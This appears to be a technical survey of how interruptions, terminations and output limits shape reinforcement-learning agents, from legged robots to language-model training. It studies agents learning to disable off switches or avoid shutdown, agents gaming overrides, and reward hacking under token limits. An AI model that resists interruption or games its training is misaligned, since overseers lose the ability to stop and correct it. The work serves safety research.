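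Endings that depend on the agent's state can teach it what to do even when it has no access to the task's reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They found that endings triggered by falling or dying gave away information about the task. For example, an agent whose predicted reward is positive can learn to stay upright to keep collecting that reward. They wanted people's choices to be the only guidance, so in the robot tasks they replaced these endings with a penalty for falling that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent.

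### Interruption as a teaching signal

Other researchers use the same effect on purpose. In the method of Chane-Sane and colleagues, breaking a physical limit gives the learner a probability δ of losing all later reward. The method computes δ from the worst current violation:

δ = the largest value, over all limits i, of pᵢ × min(violationᵢ / scaleᵢ, 1)

Here pᵢ is the highest termination probability that violating limit i can cause. It is 1 for hard limits, which the robot must never break, and lower for soft limits. The scale is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit. It shrinks as the robot improves, so small violations continue to matter.

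In simulation, this method exceeded the robot's torque limits 0.5% of the time. A rival method that builds the limits into the learning algorithm's update exceeded them 8% of the time and earned less reward. The researchers then ran their policies on a real four-legged robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time.

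Most of the failures came from one obstacle, a staircase that the robot had to climb sideways. It succeeded there in only 42.5% of attempts, and often failed because it would not step onto the stairs. Another version, in which failing to follow the commanded speed also counted as a violation, succeeded in 85%. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this version more readily tried unsafe movements to follow commands. Overall, it broke the torque limits more than three times as often. The first robot avoided the stairs much as the warehouse robot stays inside because people shut it down only outdoors.

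*SoloParkour* (2024) later applied the method to legged robots that navigate by vision, and *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) used it for robots that both walk and handle objects. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied it in a simulated lunar environment.

The follow-up to the lunar work, *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, gives the clearest measure of how much the terminations change behavior. The researchers trained one four-legged robot with the full set of limits and another with only the hard ones, then ran each through 5,000 simulated 10-second episodes.

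| Limit | Share of time broken, hard limits only | Share of time broken, all limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 13.92% | 0.006% |
| Leg joint speed | 4.89% | 0% |
| Stumbling | 3.42% | 0% |
| Unusual leg position | 38.60% | 6.45% |
| Body speed | 22.66% | 11.58% |
| Foot slipping | 4.27% | 2.52% |

The robot with all limits never fell, hit the ground with anything but its feet, or landed too hard. Violations came back when the researchers removed a single limit. Without the limit on leg position, the robot spent 52.91% of its time in unusual positions, but it kept to most other limits about as well as before. This is good evidence that the terminations caused the improvement.

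Violations of the speed limit fell only by half because obeying it made the farthest targets hard to reach. The limit was 0.25 meters per second, and these targets were 2.5 meters away, so a robot that obeyed the limit could reach them within a 10-second episode only by moving at top permitted speed the whole time. Breaking the limit put some future reward at risk but let the robot finish the task.

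*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows how a contingent interruption can lose its force. A simulated spacecraft flies up to a piece of tumbling debris, grips it and stops its spin. While gripping, the spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 meters per second, but on the way there it has to travel at about 0.1. If one limit covers the whole mission, the approach sets the scale at about 0.09. A dangerous drift of 0.01 over the limit during the grip then gives

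δ = 0.25 × 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.03

The researchers added a separate limit that applies only during contact and has its own scale and a higher maximum probability. The same drift then gives a δ of about 0.5.

They also switched off the limit on the debris's spin until the spacecraft touched it. The spacecraft can't affect the spin before contact, so this limit would have cut the reward from the first step whatever the spacecraft did. That interruption would have weakened the learning signal without teaching the agent anything. In 1,000 trials, the finished policy stopped the debris 99.5% of the time. It exceeded the limit on contact force in 0.27% of steps, and the debris never hit the spacecraft's body.

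### When a stop is a relief

Tennenholtz and colleagues write that avoiding termination and maximizing reward are aligned, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more reward. This holds in their model because rewards are never negative. If their driver lost 1 point per step instead of earning 1, a driver with no coins would lose 21.1 points on average before the passenger stopped the car, while one with four coins would lose only 1.4. The best policy would be to collect coins as fast as possible, so the passenger's stops would encourage the behavior they were meant to prevent.

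The lunar researchers also found that penalties can encourage the robot to break limits, because breaking a limit multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ, which shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If an action earns 1 point and has a penalty of 3, its net reward is −2. Breaking a limit with a δ of 0.5 changes this to −1, so the robot does better by breaking it. They therefore replaced every penalty with a bonus for the opposite behavior, such as a reward for using little power. *SoloParkour* instead adds 0.5 to the reward at each step and raises any negative total to zero.

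The sign of the reward matters for ideal agents too. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an agent that knows the true probability of every possible event and always picks the policy with the highest expected reward. No computer could run such an agent in general, but it is a theoretical model of intelligence.

They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards. In their model, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0, since having no future rewards and having only rewards of 0 both add nothing to the expected total.

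Two results follow, provided that at least one available action has a value other than zero:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Death is worth 0, and some other action is worth more.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it can. Every other action is worth less than 0.

Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values fall. If the designers added an explicit death state to the environment and lowered its reward too, the agent's preferences would stay the same.

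Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety mechanism by building an agent that destroys itself once it is capable enough to do so. They add that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to end itself.

They also studied an agent that has to learn about its environment during a single life. The longer it survives, the more it believes that it is safe, even if it isn't. If it starts out considering a safe world and one with a 5% chance of death per step equally likely, 20 steps of survival lower its probability of the dangerous world to 26%. No later experience can correct the mistake, because the agent can't learn from its own death. A training algorithm can learn from such interruptions, because it runs many episodes and records the ones that ended early.

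### One interruption, three lessons

The two theorems cover rewards that all have the same sign, but many tasks mix a penalty per step with a reward at the end. For example, a robot might lose 1 point per step and earn 10 points for reaching a goal, with no discounting. If the robot leaves a marked lane, a supervisor ends the episode at once. The robot loses no points for leaving the lane, and the learner counts all later reward as 0.

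| Steps to the goal | Total reward from continuing | Value lost in a stop | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | −10 | Leaving the lane |
| 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 | Staying in the lane |

The robot has full control over the interruption in all three rows. The same interruption can teach it to seek a stop, be indifferent to one or avoid one, depending on the value lost. When the robot is 20 steps from the goal, an action that raises the hazard by 0.1 gains it 1 point on average. When it is 5 steps away, the same action loses it half a point on average.

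Designers can change what the robot learns without changing the supervisor. If being stopped carried a 15-point penalty, the robot would do better to walk to the goal even from 20 steps away. Removing the per-step penalty would also work, since reaching the goal would then be worth 10 points from anywhere.

The value lost also depends on the agent's current skill. A beginner 5 steps from the goal might wander for 30 steps before finding it, for a total of −20. Training would then favor leaving the lane, and a robot that always left would never get the practice that makes the walk worthwhile.

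Such details mattered when Reda and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with different bonuses for staying upright. The walker also earned reward for moving forward and lost some for effort. With a bonus of 1 point per step, it learned to walk. With no bonus, it tended to settle on falling forward, probably because a lunge earned some reward for speed and, before it could walk, it had little to lose by falling. With a bonus of 5, a fall lost so much future reward that the walker balanced in place and never took a step.

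## How the learner records an interruption

An agent can influence an interruption and still not learn to avoid it, because what it learns also depends on how the learning algorithm counts the reward the agent missed.

### Emergency stops without a penalty

The most direct test is in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. A simulated spacecraft has to land on the moon while a second, well-trained policy acts as an expert that can trigger an emergency stop, ending the episode. By default, the expert stops the lander whenever its action is worse than the expert's own choice by more than a set margin.

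The researchers' method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), has no access to the task's reward. It normally gives a reward of −1 for each stop and pulls the agent toward its original policy, which already contains some information about landing. In the test, each stop gave a reward of 0 and counted as a termination, yet the lander learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed.

Even when a stop carries no penalty, the agent loses whatever reward it expected from continuing. RIFT's objective has other terms, including one for acting like the original policy, and the agent can't earn reward from them once the episode is over. In the notation of the general argument, V_cut was 0 and V(s′) was evidently higher.

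RIFT therefore records stops as truncations. If e is 1 when a stop occurs, the target for the stopped step is −e under termination and −e + γV(s′) under truncation. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and V(s′) is 10, so the target would have been 9 without a stop:

| Reward for the stop | Recorded as | Target | Loss from the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Termination | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | Truncation | 9 | 0 |
| −1 | Termination | −1 | 10 |
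| −1 | Truncation | 8 | 1 |

Under truncation, the loss is exactly the penalty the designers chose, wherever the stop happens. Under termination, the agent also loses future reward, which can be much larger than both the penalty and the pull toward the original policy. The researchers also chose truncation because their proofs assume that stops don't change the rules of the environment, and a termination adds an ending that the task doesn't have.

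Truncation, like bootstrapping at time limits, works only if V(s′) is a reasonable estimate. Emergency stops make V(s′) harder to learn. If every arrival in s′ triggers a stop, the agent never acts from s′, so the learner never updates V(s′). In a table of values that starts at 0, V(s′) would stay at 0, and truncation would give the same target as termination. With a neural network, the estimate would have to come from similar states.

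### What a penalty for stops teaches

In the main experiments, where each stop carried a penalty, the researchers compared RIFT with RLIF, an earlier method that penalizes stops in the same way but doesn't pull the agent toward its original policy. In one experiment, the expert stopped the lander only if it was descending too fast near the ground. Both agents learned to avoid the stops, RIFT's by landing safely and RLIF's by staying away from the ground.

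RLIF's solution was good by its own standard, because a lander that never descends is never stopped. The stops ruled out one way of landing badly but gave the lander no reason to land. When the researchers extended the forbidden region to cover some of the expert's own approaches, RIFT produced a new solution in which the landers came down more slowly than either the expert or the original policy, and some circled back for a second attempt if the first failed.

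The researchers also added false stops, which came at random when the lander had done nothing wrong. They measured this noise as the chance of at least one false stop during an attempt as long as a normal successful landing.

| Attempts with a false stop | RIFT's success rate | RLIF's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 66% |
| 60% | 95% | 56% |
| 90% | 91% | 67% |
| 95% | 85% | 38% |
| 99% | 61% | 59% |

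RLIF's results varied too much between runs to show a clear trend. RIFT's decline is clear, but the researchers attribute it to missing data. If a landing takes 200 steps, a false-stop rate of 90% per attempt corresponds to about 1.1% per step, and only one attempt in ten reaches the ground. At 99%, only one in a hundred does, so the learner rarely sees a landing. The false stops themselves give the learner little reason to prefer one safe action over another, because every safe action carries the same risk and truncation keeps the penalty for a stop at 1.

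Missed stops did much less harm. When the expert failed to react on 99% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT still landed 95% of the time. A missed stop only shrinks the average penalty, and the episode continues to produce data.

Delaying the stop tested whether the learner could attribute the loss to the right action. RLIF succeeded in 62% of attempts with no delay and in 1% when the stop came 32 steps after the mistake. RIFT succeeded in at least 99% at every delay, up to 64 steps. But RIFT also had the original policy to guide it, so this result doesn't show that it traced each late stop to its cause.

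### Interruption as a forced change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong approached the problem from another direction. They treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, instead of an event in the environment. Their model has three parts:

- I(h) gives the probability that the history h calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button.
- π_INT is the policy that takes over, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff.
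- θ is the probability that the agent obeys when the history calls for an interruption.

The agent then takes action a with probability

θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

where π is its ordinary policy. An override of this kind doesn't have to end the episode, although it does so in effect if the agent must stand still until time runs out. The number θ belongs to the agent. It measures how reliably the agent responds to the button, whereas the chance that someone presses the button is a fact about the world.

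An agent is safely interruptible if overrides during training don't distort what it finally learns. More exactly, for every choice of I and π_INT there must be some schedule on which θ rises toward 1 while

V(best policy) − V(agent's ordinary policy) → 0

Both values are calculated from the situations that the overridden agent actually reached, on the assumption that no further overrides will come. The definition therefore requires the agent to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. The warehouse robot would have to keep going outside for boxes, no matter how often people had shut it down in the rain.

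Such an agent has no reason to prepare for an interruption either. Orseau and Armstrong left open the case of a scheduled interruption, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, where the agent should arrange its work so that the pause does little damage. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

### Two states and three values

A small example with two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor of 0.5 shows how an agent can fail to meet the definition. The agent starts in s₁, where it can take action b, which earns 0.9 and keeps it there, or action a, which earns 1 and moves it to s₂. In s₂, action a again earns 1, but an override can force the agent to take b, which earns 0 there.

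Without overrides, always taking a is best. It earns 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Now suppose the agent obeys at least half the overrides in s₂. Even if the overrides stopped after the second step, always taking a would be worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

Staying in s₁ and taking b has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and no override happens there. An agent that maximizes its reward with the overrides included therefore stays in s₁. Its value remains 0.2 below the 2 it could get without overrides, so the agent is not safely interruptible.

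Q-learning avoids this failure because its target assumes the best available action in the next state, so the overrides in s₂ don't affect its values for actions in s₁. It values a in s₁ at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and b at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it prefers a.

Sarsa's target uses the agent's actual next action, which in s₂ is the forced one at least half the time. This brings the estimate for a in s₁ below 1.75, so the agent learns to choose b and avoid the overrides. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with one change and called the resulting algorithm Safe-Sarsa. After an override, its update uses an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy instead of the forced one.

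They also proved a weaker result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. For this agent, the gap shrinks to zero only on average over time. They offered the result as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

### A button that sometimes has to fail

These proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If an override always takes over in some state, the agent never learns what its other actions would do there. The agent must therefore ignore some overrides and keep exploring.

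One schedule that works depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited the state. The agent explores at random with probability c/√n and obeys an override with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If someone tries to override the agent on every visit, the chance of a free, random action is

(c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/n

The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. But the sum grows very slowly. With both constants equal to 1, the agent gets about 5 free random actions in the first 100 visits, 10 in the first 10,000 and 14 in the first million.

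Another schedule depends on the total number of steps, t, and sets the two probabilities to c/log t and 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, an agent that has run for a million steps still ignores about 7% of overrides, which would be a serious defect in a real emergency button. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that these rates cover the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster rates may work in practice.

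### The off switch and the whisky

Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action its update uses. Leike and colleagues had explained it by whether the algorithm is off-policy or on-policy. An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, whereas an on-policy algorithm such as Sarsa learns the value of the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction is the wrong one, because two on-policy versions of Sarsa behave differently.

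| Algorithm | Type | Next action in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | The best available | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | One drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | The one carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | None, since only total reward counts | Yes | No |

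Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, given enough exploration, converge to the values that would be correct if nothing ever modified the agent's actions. Virtual Sarsa makes the same correction as Safe-Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account but ignores the chance of one at the current step, and in some environments no policy satisfies its equations.

The off-switch grid shows how an override drops out of Q-learning's estimates. In the cell where the agent may freeze, the override forces it to move up, into a wall, and Q-learning lowers its estimate for "up" in that cell. It updates its estimate for "left", the way to the goal, only when the agent moves left, which happens only in episodes without an override. The estimate for the previous cell bootstraps from the better action, "left". Apart from discounting, Q-learning therefore values the direct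 route at 42 points and the detour over the button at 38, so the agent does not press the button.

A designer would want this from an off switch, but the whisky grid shows the drawback. Leike and colleagues placed a flask of whisky on the way to a gold coin worth 50 points. Drinking it earns 5 points and raises the agent's rate of random actions to 90%, which makes the coin hard to reach. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and made the random moves lead mostly away from the coin. Q-learning calculates the value of drinking as if the agent would collect the 5 points and then walk straight to the gold. The random moves never lower that value, for the same reason that freezing never lowered the value of the direct route.

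An algorithm that ignores interruption in this way also ignores damage to itself. A robot might learn to leave its off switch alone, but the same update could keep it from learning that a certain movement wears out its motors.

The insensitivity is also easy to lose. Leike and colleagues set Rainbow to bootstrap after a single step. When Rainbow used the actual rewards from three steps before bootstrapping, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those rewards included the results of the random moves. Longer returns like these are common in reinforcement learning, and they include the effects of an override. Virtual Sarsa was also somewhat unstable. In the off-switch grid, some of its runs went back and forth between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to a fixed learning rate.

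### Proposed and executed actions

A designer can get the right behavior in both grids by recording the two kinds of interference differently. The record should show the action that the override forced for the off switch, but the action that the agent proposed for the whisky. Q-learning then treats the random moves as part of the environment, where proposing to go right often leads somewhere else, and learns to avoid drinking. This works only if the interference depends on the agent's choice in the current state, so it fails if a supervisor reacts to the policy as a whole.

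Robotics researchers face the same decision when they use a safety filter, a program that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes it as a choice between safeguarding the environment and safeguarding the policy. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the agent learns a policy that is unsafe without the filter.

According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), on-policy algorithms must store the action the agent proposed, while off-policy algorithms can store either that or the corrected action that was executed. An agent trained on its proposed actions may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) explains one way this happens. Many proposals lead to the same corrected action, so an actor-critic learner can overvalue a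 dangerous proposal whose consequences it never saw. With that paper's method, the robots learn from the executed actions instead, so that they can eventually operate without the filter.

A learner that treats overrides as a normal part of the task can learn to rely on them when they spare it a loss and to avoid them when they reduce its reward.

### Learning from someone else's interruptions

With several agents, each can learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car gets more reward for arriving sooner, so it learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking.

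The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so the paper replaces the test of optimality with a condition on each update. Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the update must have the same distribution whether or not interruptions are possible, and agents must also keep exploring.

Q-learners meet this condition if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own. Suppose two agents earn 1 point when they choose the same number, 0 or 1. The second agent currently prefers 1 and explores 10% of the time, so the first agent earns a point 5% of the times it chooses 0. If overrides force the second agent to choose 1 on 90% of steps, this falls to 0.5%. The first agent can't tell that an override caused the change.

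The remedy is to signal every agent when an override has affected any of them, so that they can all drop that step from their training data. Dropping steps is safe here because the decision to override comes before the outcome and doesn't depend on it.

### Policy gradients and missing records

All these remedies need extra information. Truncation needs a value estimate for the state where the episode stopped, and safe interruptibility needs a record of which actions an override forced and estimates of what the agent's own choices would have earned. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible.

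Even when the record marks which actions were forced, a policy gradient can still teach the agent to avoid interruption. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that a full override masks the update for the forced step. The agent's parameters had no effect on that action, so its gradient is zero. But the agent's earlier choices still get credit or blame for everything that followed, including the forced stretch. In the two-state example, a policy gradient would skip the forced action in s₂ and still lower the probability of the move that led there.

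One correction is to reweight the data by how likely the agent's own policy was to produce it. Suppose overrides take effect half the time in s₂ and the agent's own policy always chooses a. Each free choice of a gets a weight of 2, because it happened half as often as it would have without overrides. Each forced b gets a weight of 0. The average reward in s₂ is then 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, as it would be without overrides. If overrides take effect 90% of the time, the weight of each free choice rises to 10. The weights of three free choices in a row multiply to 1,000, so the few episodes that avoid overrides dominate the update.

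*SafeExplorer* (2026) deals with a harder version, in which a recovery controller takes over for several steps whenever the agent leaves a safe region. The objective is still the return of the agent's own policy. If the controller chooses deterministically from a continuous range of actions, its actions have no probability density, so the usual weights are undefined.

Without any correction, the result can be hard to predict. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, evolution strategies and three value-based algorithms on a choice among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that mostly carried out the options the policy made least likely. The value-based algorithms always chose the best option and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies favored the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and the middle option and averaged −0.54, so it responded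 to the interference but did not profit from it.

When a learner has only complete returns, it counts the missing future of an interrupted attempt as zero, as if the attempt had terminated. The designer can still leave interrupted attempts out of the update, which is called masking. Some developers do this with language-model answers that run too long. Whether masking removes the pressure to avoid interruption depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, two equally frequent actions have hazards of 0.3 and 0.2, and an attempt returns 10 if it finishes and 0 if not. The table gives each action's return minus the baseline, averaged over all attempts, with masked attempts contributing zero.

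| Interrupted attempts | Baseline | Hazard of 0.3 | Hazard of 0.2 | Advantage of the safer action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as 0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Masked | 0 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Masked | 7.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Masked | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking interrupted attempts changes nothing when the baseline is 0, because an attempt that returned 0 would not have changed the policy anyway. The pressure to avoid interruption disappears only if the baseline equals the average return of the completed attempts. Otherwise, the safer action gains probability only because more of its attempts are completed and counted.

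Masking can also hide real differences between actions. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* makes this point about deleting every episode that contains an interruption. Suppose one action pays 1 point half the time and nothing otherwise. Another pays 1 point a third of the time and otherwise leads to a state where a supervisor always steps in. After the deletions, the second action appears to pay 1 point every time. A learner that estimates values from the remaining episodes would choose it, and the supervisor would have to interrupt two attempts out of three.

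## Language models: why a fixed output limit depends on behavior

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When developers train one by reinforcement learning, each answer is an episode and each token is an action. Long answers take a lot of computation, so developers set a maximum length, often several thousand tokens. An answer that reaches the maximum stops there, usually before it has given a result.

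This limit works like the one that resets the cart after 500 words of status reports. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and a proof takes 12 steps. A model that uses 500 tokens per step needs 6,000 tokens, so it finishes. A model that uses 1,000 tokens per step is cut off after 8 steps. Both have the same limit, but how far each gets before reaching it depends on how the model writes. If the clock in the causal test measures progress through the proof, the limit is behavior-contingent.

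If time is measured in tokens, the same limit is exogenous, but how time is measured doesn't change what training favors. Either way, the model can make being cut off very unlikely by writing less, and nothing it writes can raise the limit.

### Scoring answers in groups

A popular way to train language models to reason is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16, and a program scores each one, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learner then computes an advantage for each answer:

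advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update then works as in other policy-gradient methods. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that GRPO uses the group average as the baseline, so it needs no value function.

Without a value function, the learner has no estimate of what an unfinished answer would have earned, so it can't bootstrap. The trainer can score the answer as a failure or mask it. Language model researchers call any answer that hits the limit "truncated", but in reinforcement learning terms, scoring it zero treats the cutoff as termination.

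### The Skywork experiment

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, studied what a model learns from such a limit. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters that already wrote long chains of reasoning. In the first stage, the limit was about 8,000 tokens (8K), and an answer that ran over it scored 0.

They showed that the expected reward on a prompt is then a product:

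J = p × r̄

Here p is the probability that the answer finishes within the limit, and r̄ is the accuracy of the answers that finish. A small change in the policy changes the reward by about

ΔJ ≈ r̄ · Δp + p · Δr̄

The first term is the incentive to avoid being cut off. It is the change in the chance of interruption times the expected reward for a finished answer. The corresponding term in the general argument is the change in hazard times the value lost. The second term is the incentive to reason better.

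Suppose 60% of answers finish and half of those are right, for an expected reward of 0.30. If the share that finishes rises to 90% while accuracy among finished answers falls to 45%, the expected reward rises to 0.405. Training can therefore increase reward for a while by shortening answers, even if the finished ones get worse.

This is close to what happened. At first, the limit cut off about 40% of answers. Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply, so the early gain came mainly from fewer answers being cut off. Accuracy among finished answers began to improve only after that. The answers that finished at first probably came mostly from easier problems, and shorter writing would have let the model finish more of the harder ones, so the fall may not mean that it reasoned worse on any given problem.

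The model also gave shorter answers in tests with a higher token limit than in training. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with a limit of 32K tokens, the average answer shrank from about 12.5K tokens to 5.4K, and accuracy stayed about the same. The training was therefore not safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, since it changed how the model behaved when it was unlikely to be cut off.

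When He and colleagues raised the limit in later stages, answers grew longer and accuracy improved, so the change was not permanent. In a separate comparison, they trained one model with a 16K limit throughout and another with an 8K limit for the first 540 steps and 16K afterward. Both reached about 60% accuracy on AIME 2024, but the second took about 100 fewer hours to train.

### Three ways to score a cut answer

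He and colleagues also tested whether masking would make the model concentrate on accuracy instead of length. They compared three schemes. To see how these differ, take a group of 16 answers in which 5 are right, 5 are wrong and 6 hit the limit:

| Scheme | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if cut | Share of cut answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut answers 0 | 1.48 | −0.67 | −0.67 | Fell sharply |
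| Mask them, but count them in the group average | 1.48 | −0.67 | 0 | In between |
| Mask them and leave them out of the average | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | Rose steadily |

The advantages are for the example, and the last column gives the experimental result.

In the first scheme, the advantages of the ten finished answers add up to about 4, and those of the six cut answers to about −4, so the update pushes toward finishing and away from running over. The second scheme keeps only the push toward finishing, which fits its intermediate result. In the third, the advantages of the finished answers add up to 0, so the update pushes toward neither outcome overall. In this case, masking removes the average pressure to avoid interruption, as in the earlier example with two hazards.

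Yet cutoffs became more common under the third scheme. Overall training accuracy fell, although accuracy among finished answers rose. He and colleagues called this a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers didn't intend.

The scoring rule could cause this. In the example, a line of reasoning with a 20% chance of being right has an average advantage of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 if it finishes and 0 if it hits the limit. Training then favors hitting the limit whenever the answer is likely to be worse than the group's average. The robot that left its lane had a similar incentive, because being interrupted spared it a long and heavily penalized walk.

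When He and colleagues tested the three models with a 32K limit, all three were equally accurate. The model trained with a score of 0 for cut-off answers used the fewest tokens, so they used no mask in their final training.

### Tighter limits, shorter answers

If the cut causes the shortening, tighter limits should shorten answers more. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, trained a smaller model under three limits and counted cut answers as wrong. They then tested it on four sets of math problems:

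| Limit during training | Average length in tests | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 tokens | 2,009 | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% |

The limit affected hard problems most. More than 75% of answers to the AIME questions exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on an easier set.

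*Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning, offers an explanation for the shortening. It proves that GRPO pushes toward longer answers if and only if the right answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones. Answers that hit the limit are the longest in their group, so counting them as wrong raises the average length of the wrong answers. In the group of 16, suppose the ten finished answers average 5,000 tokens, whether right or wrong, and the other six stop at 8,000. Wrong answers then average about 6,600 tokens and right answers 5,000, so the update pushes toward shorter answers.

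Answers can also get shorter during training when a model isn't learning to avoid cuts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another cause. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a short answer counts for more. This favors short answers when they are right and long ones when they are wrong. This can't explain the result from He and colleagues, because they had removed the averaging.

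Rewards can also shorten answers when the output limit cuts off hardly any of them. In another experiment, Liu, Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 16,384 tokens, which answers rarely reached, and gave a bonus for correct answers below a much shorter target length. A version that adapted the target to each problem's difficulty used 63% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points.

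Cutting answers off doesn't always train a model to write shorter ones. *ESPO* (2026) trains a model with a rule that stops an answer partway through when a running measure of "regret" crosses a threshold. The researchers recorded how long the answers would have been without these stops, and this length stayed close to that of a model trained with ordinary PPO. The stops depended on the model's behavior, but length alone didn't trigger them.

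### Cut answers that deserved better

Scoring every cut answer as a failure also penalizes sound reasoning that reached the output limit before it finished. *DAPO* found that this destabilized training. With cut answers masked, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%.

They then added a gradual penalty for length. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens loses nothing. Between there and the hard limit of 20,480 tokens, the trainer adds

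(16,384 − length) / 4,096

to its reward. A right answer normally earns 1, so it earns 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at 20,480. Adding the penalty to a version that already included masking and one other change raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The penalty favors brevity even among answers that finish, so the model can learn to write less without hitting the limit. Masking alone would have removed some of that pressure.

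Whether masking helps depends on how tight the limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that it helped with a limit of 8K tokens, helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without it did better and wrote more concisely. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, also found a clear benefit at 8K, but at 20K masking led to longer answers. With a generous limit, the mask mainly removed unproductive answers, such as repetitive ones, which a trainer has good reason to discourage. Masking is more useful when the limit is tight enough to cut off answers that were on their way to being right.

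In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how masking cut answers affects length by training models to write code with different shares of those answers masked. The more they masked, the faster answers grew and the closer their length settled to the limit. Masking only 30% made answers grow about as fast as masking all of them. With full masking, accuracy rose quickly and then fell quickly. Their best version masked only a random share of cut answers, excluding any that had already gone wrong or were repeating themselves. It detected repetition by comparing the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them.

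Li and colleagues' formula still counts cut-off answers in the group average. So did the intermediate scheme in the Skywork experiment, but that scheme did not push answer lengths toward the limit. The difference may be due to the models. Li and colleagues used the Qwen3 family, whose answers tend to grow during training, while the Skywork model started out writing far more than the limit allowed. Masking probably mainly removes a restraint on an existing tendency to write more, rather than creating that tendency.

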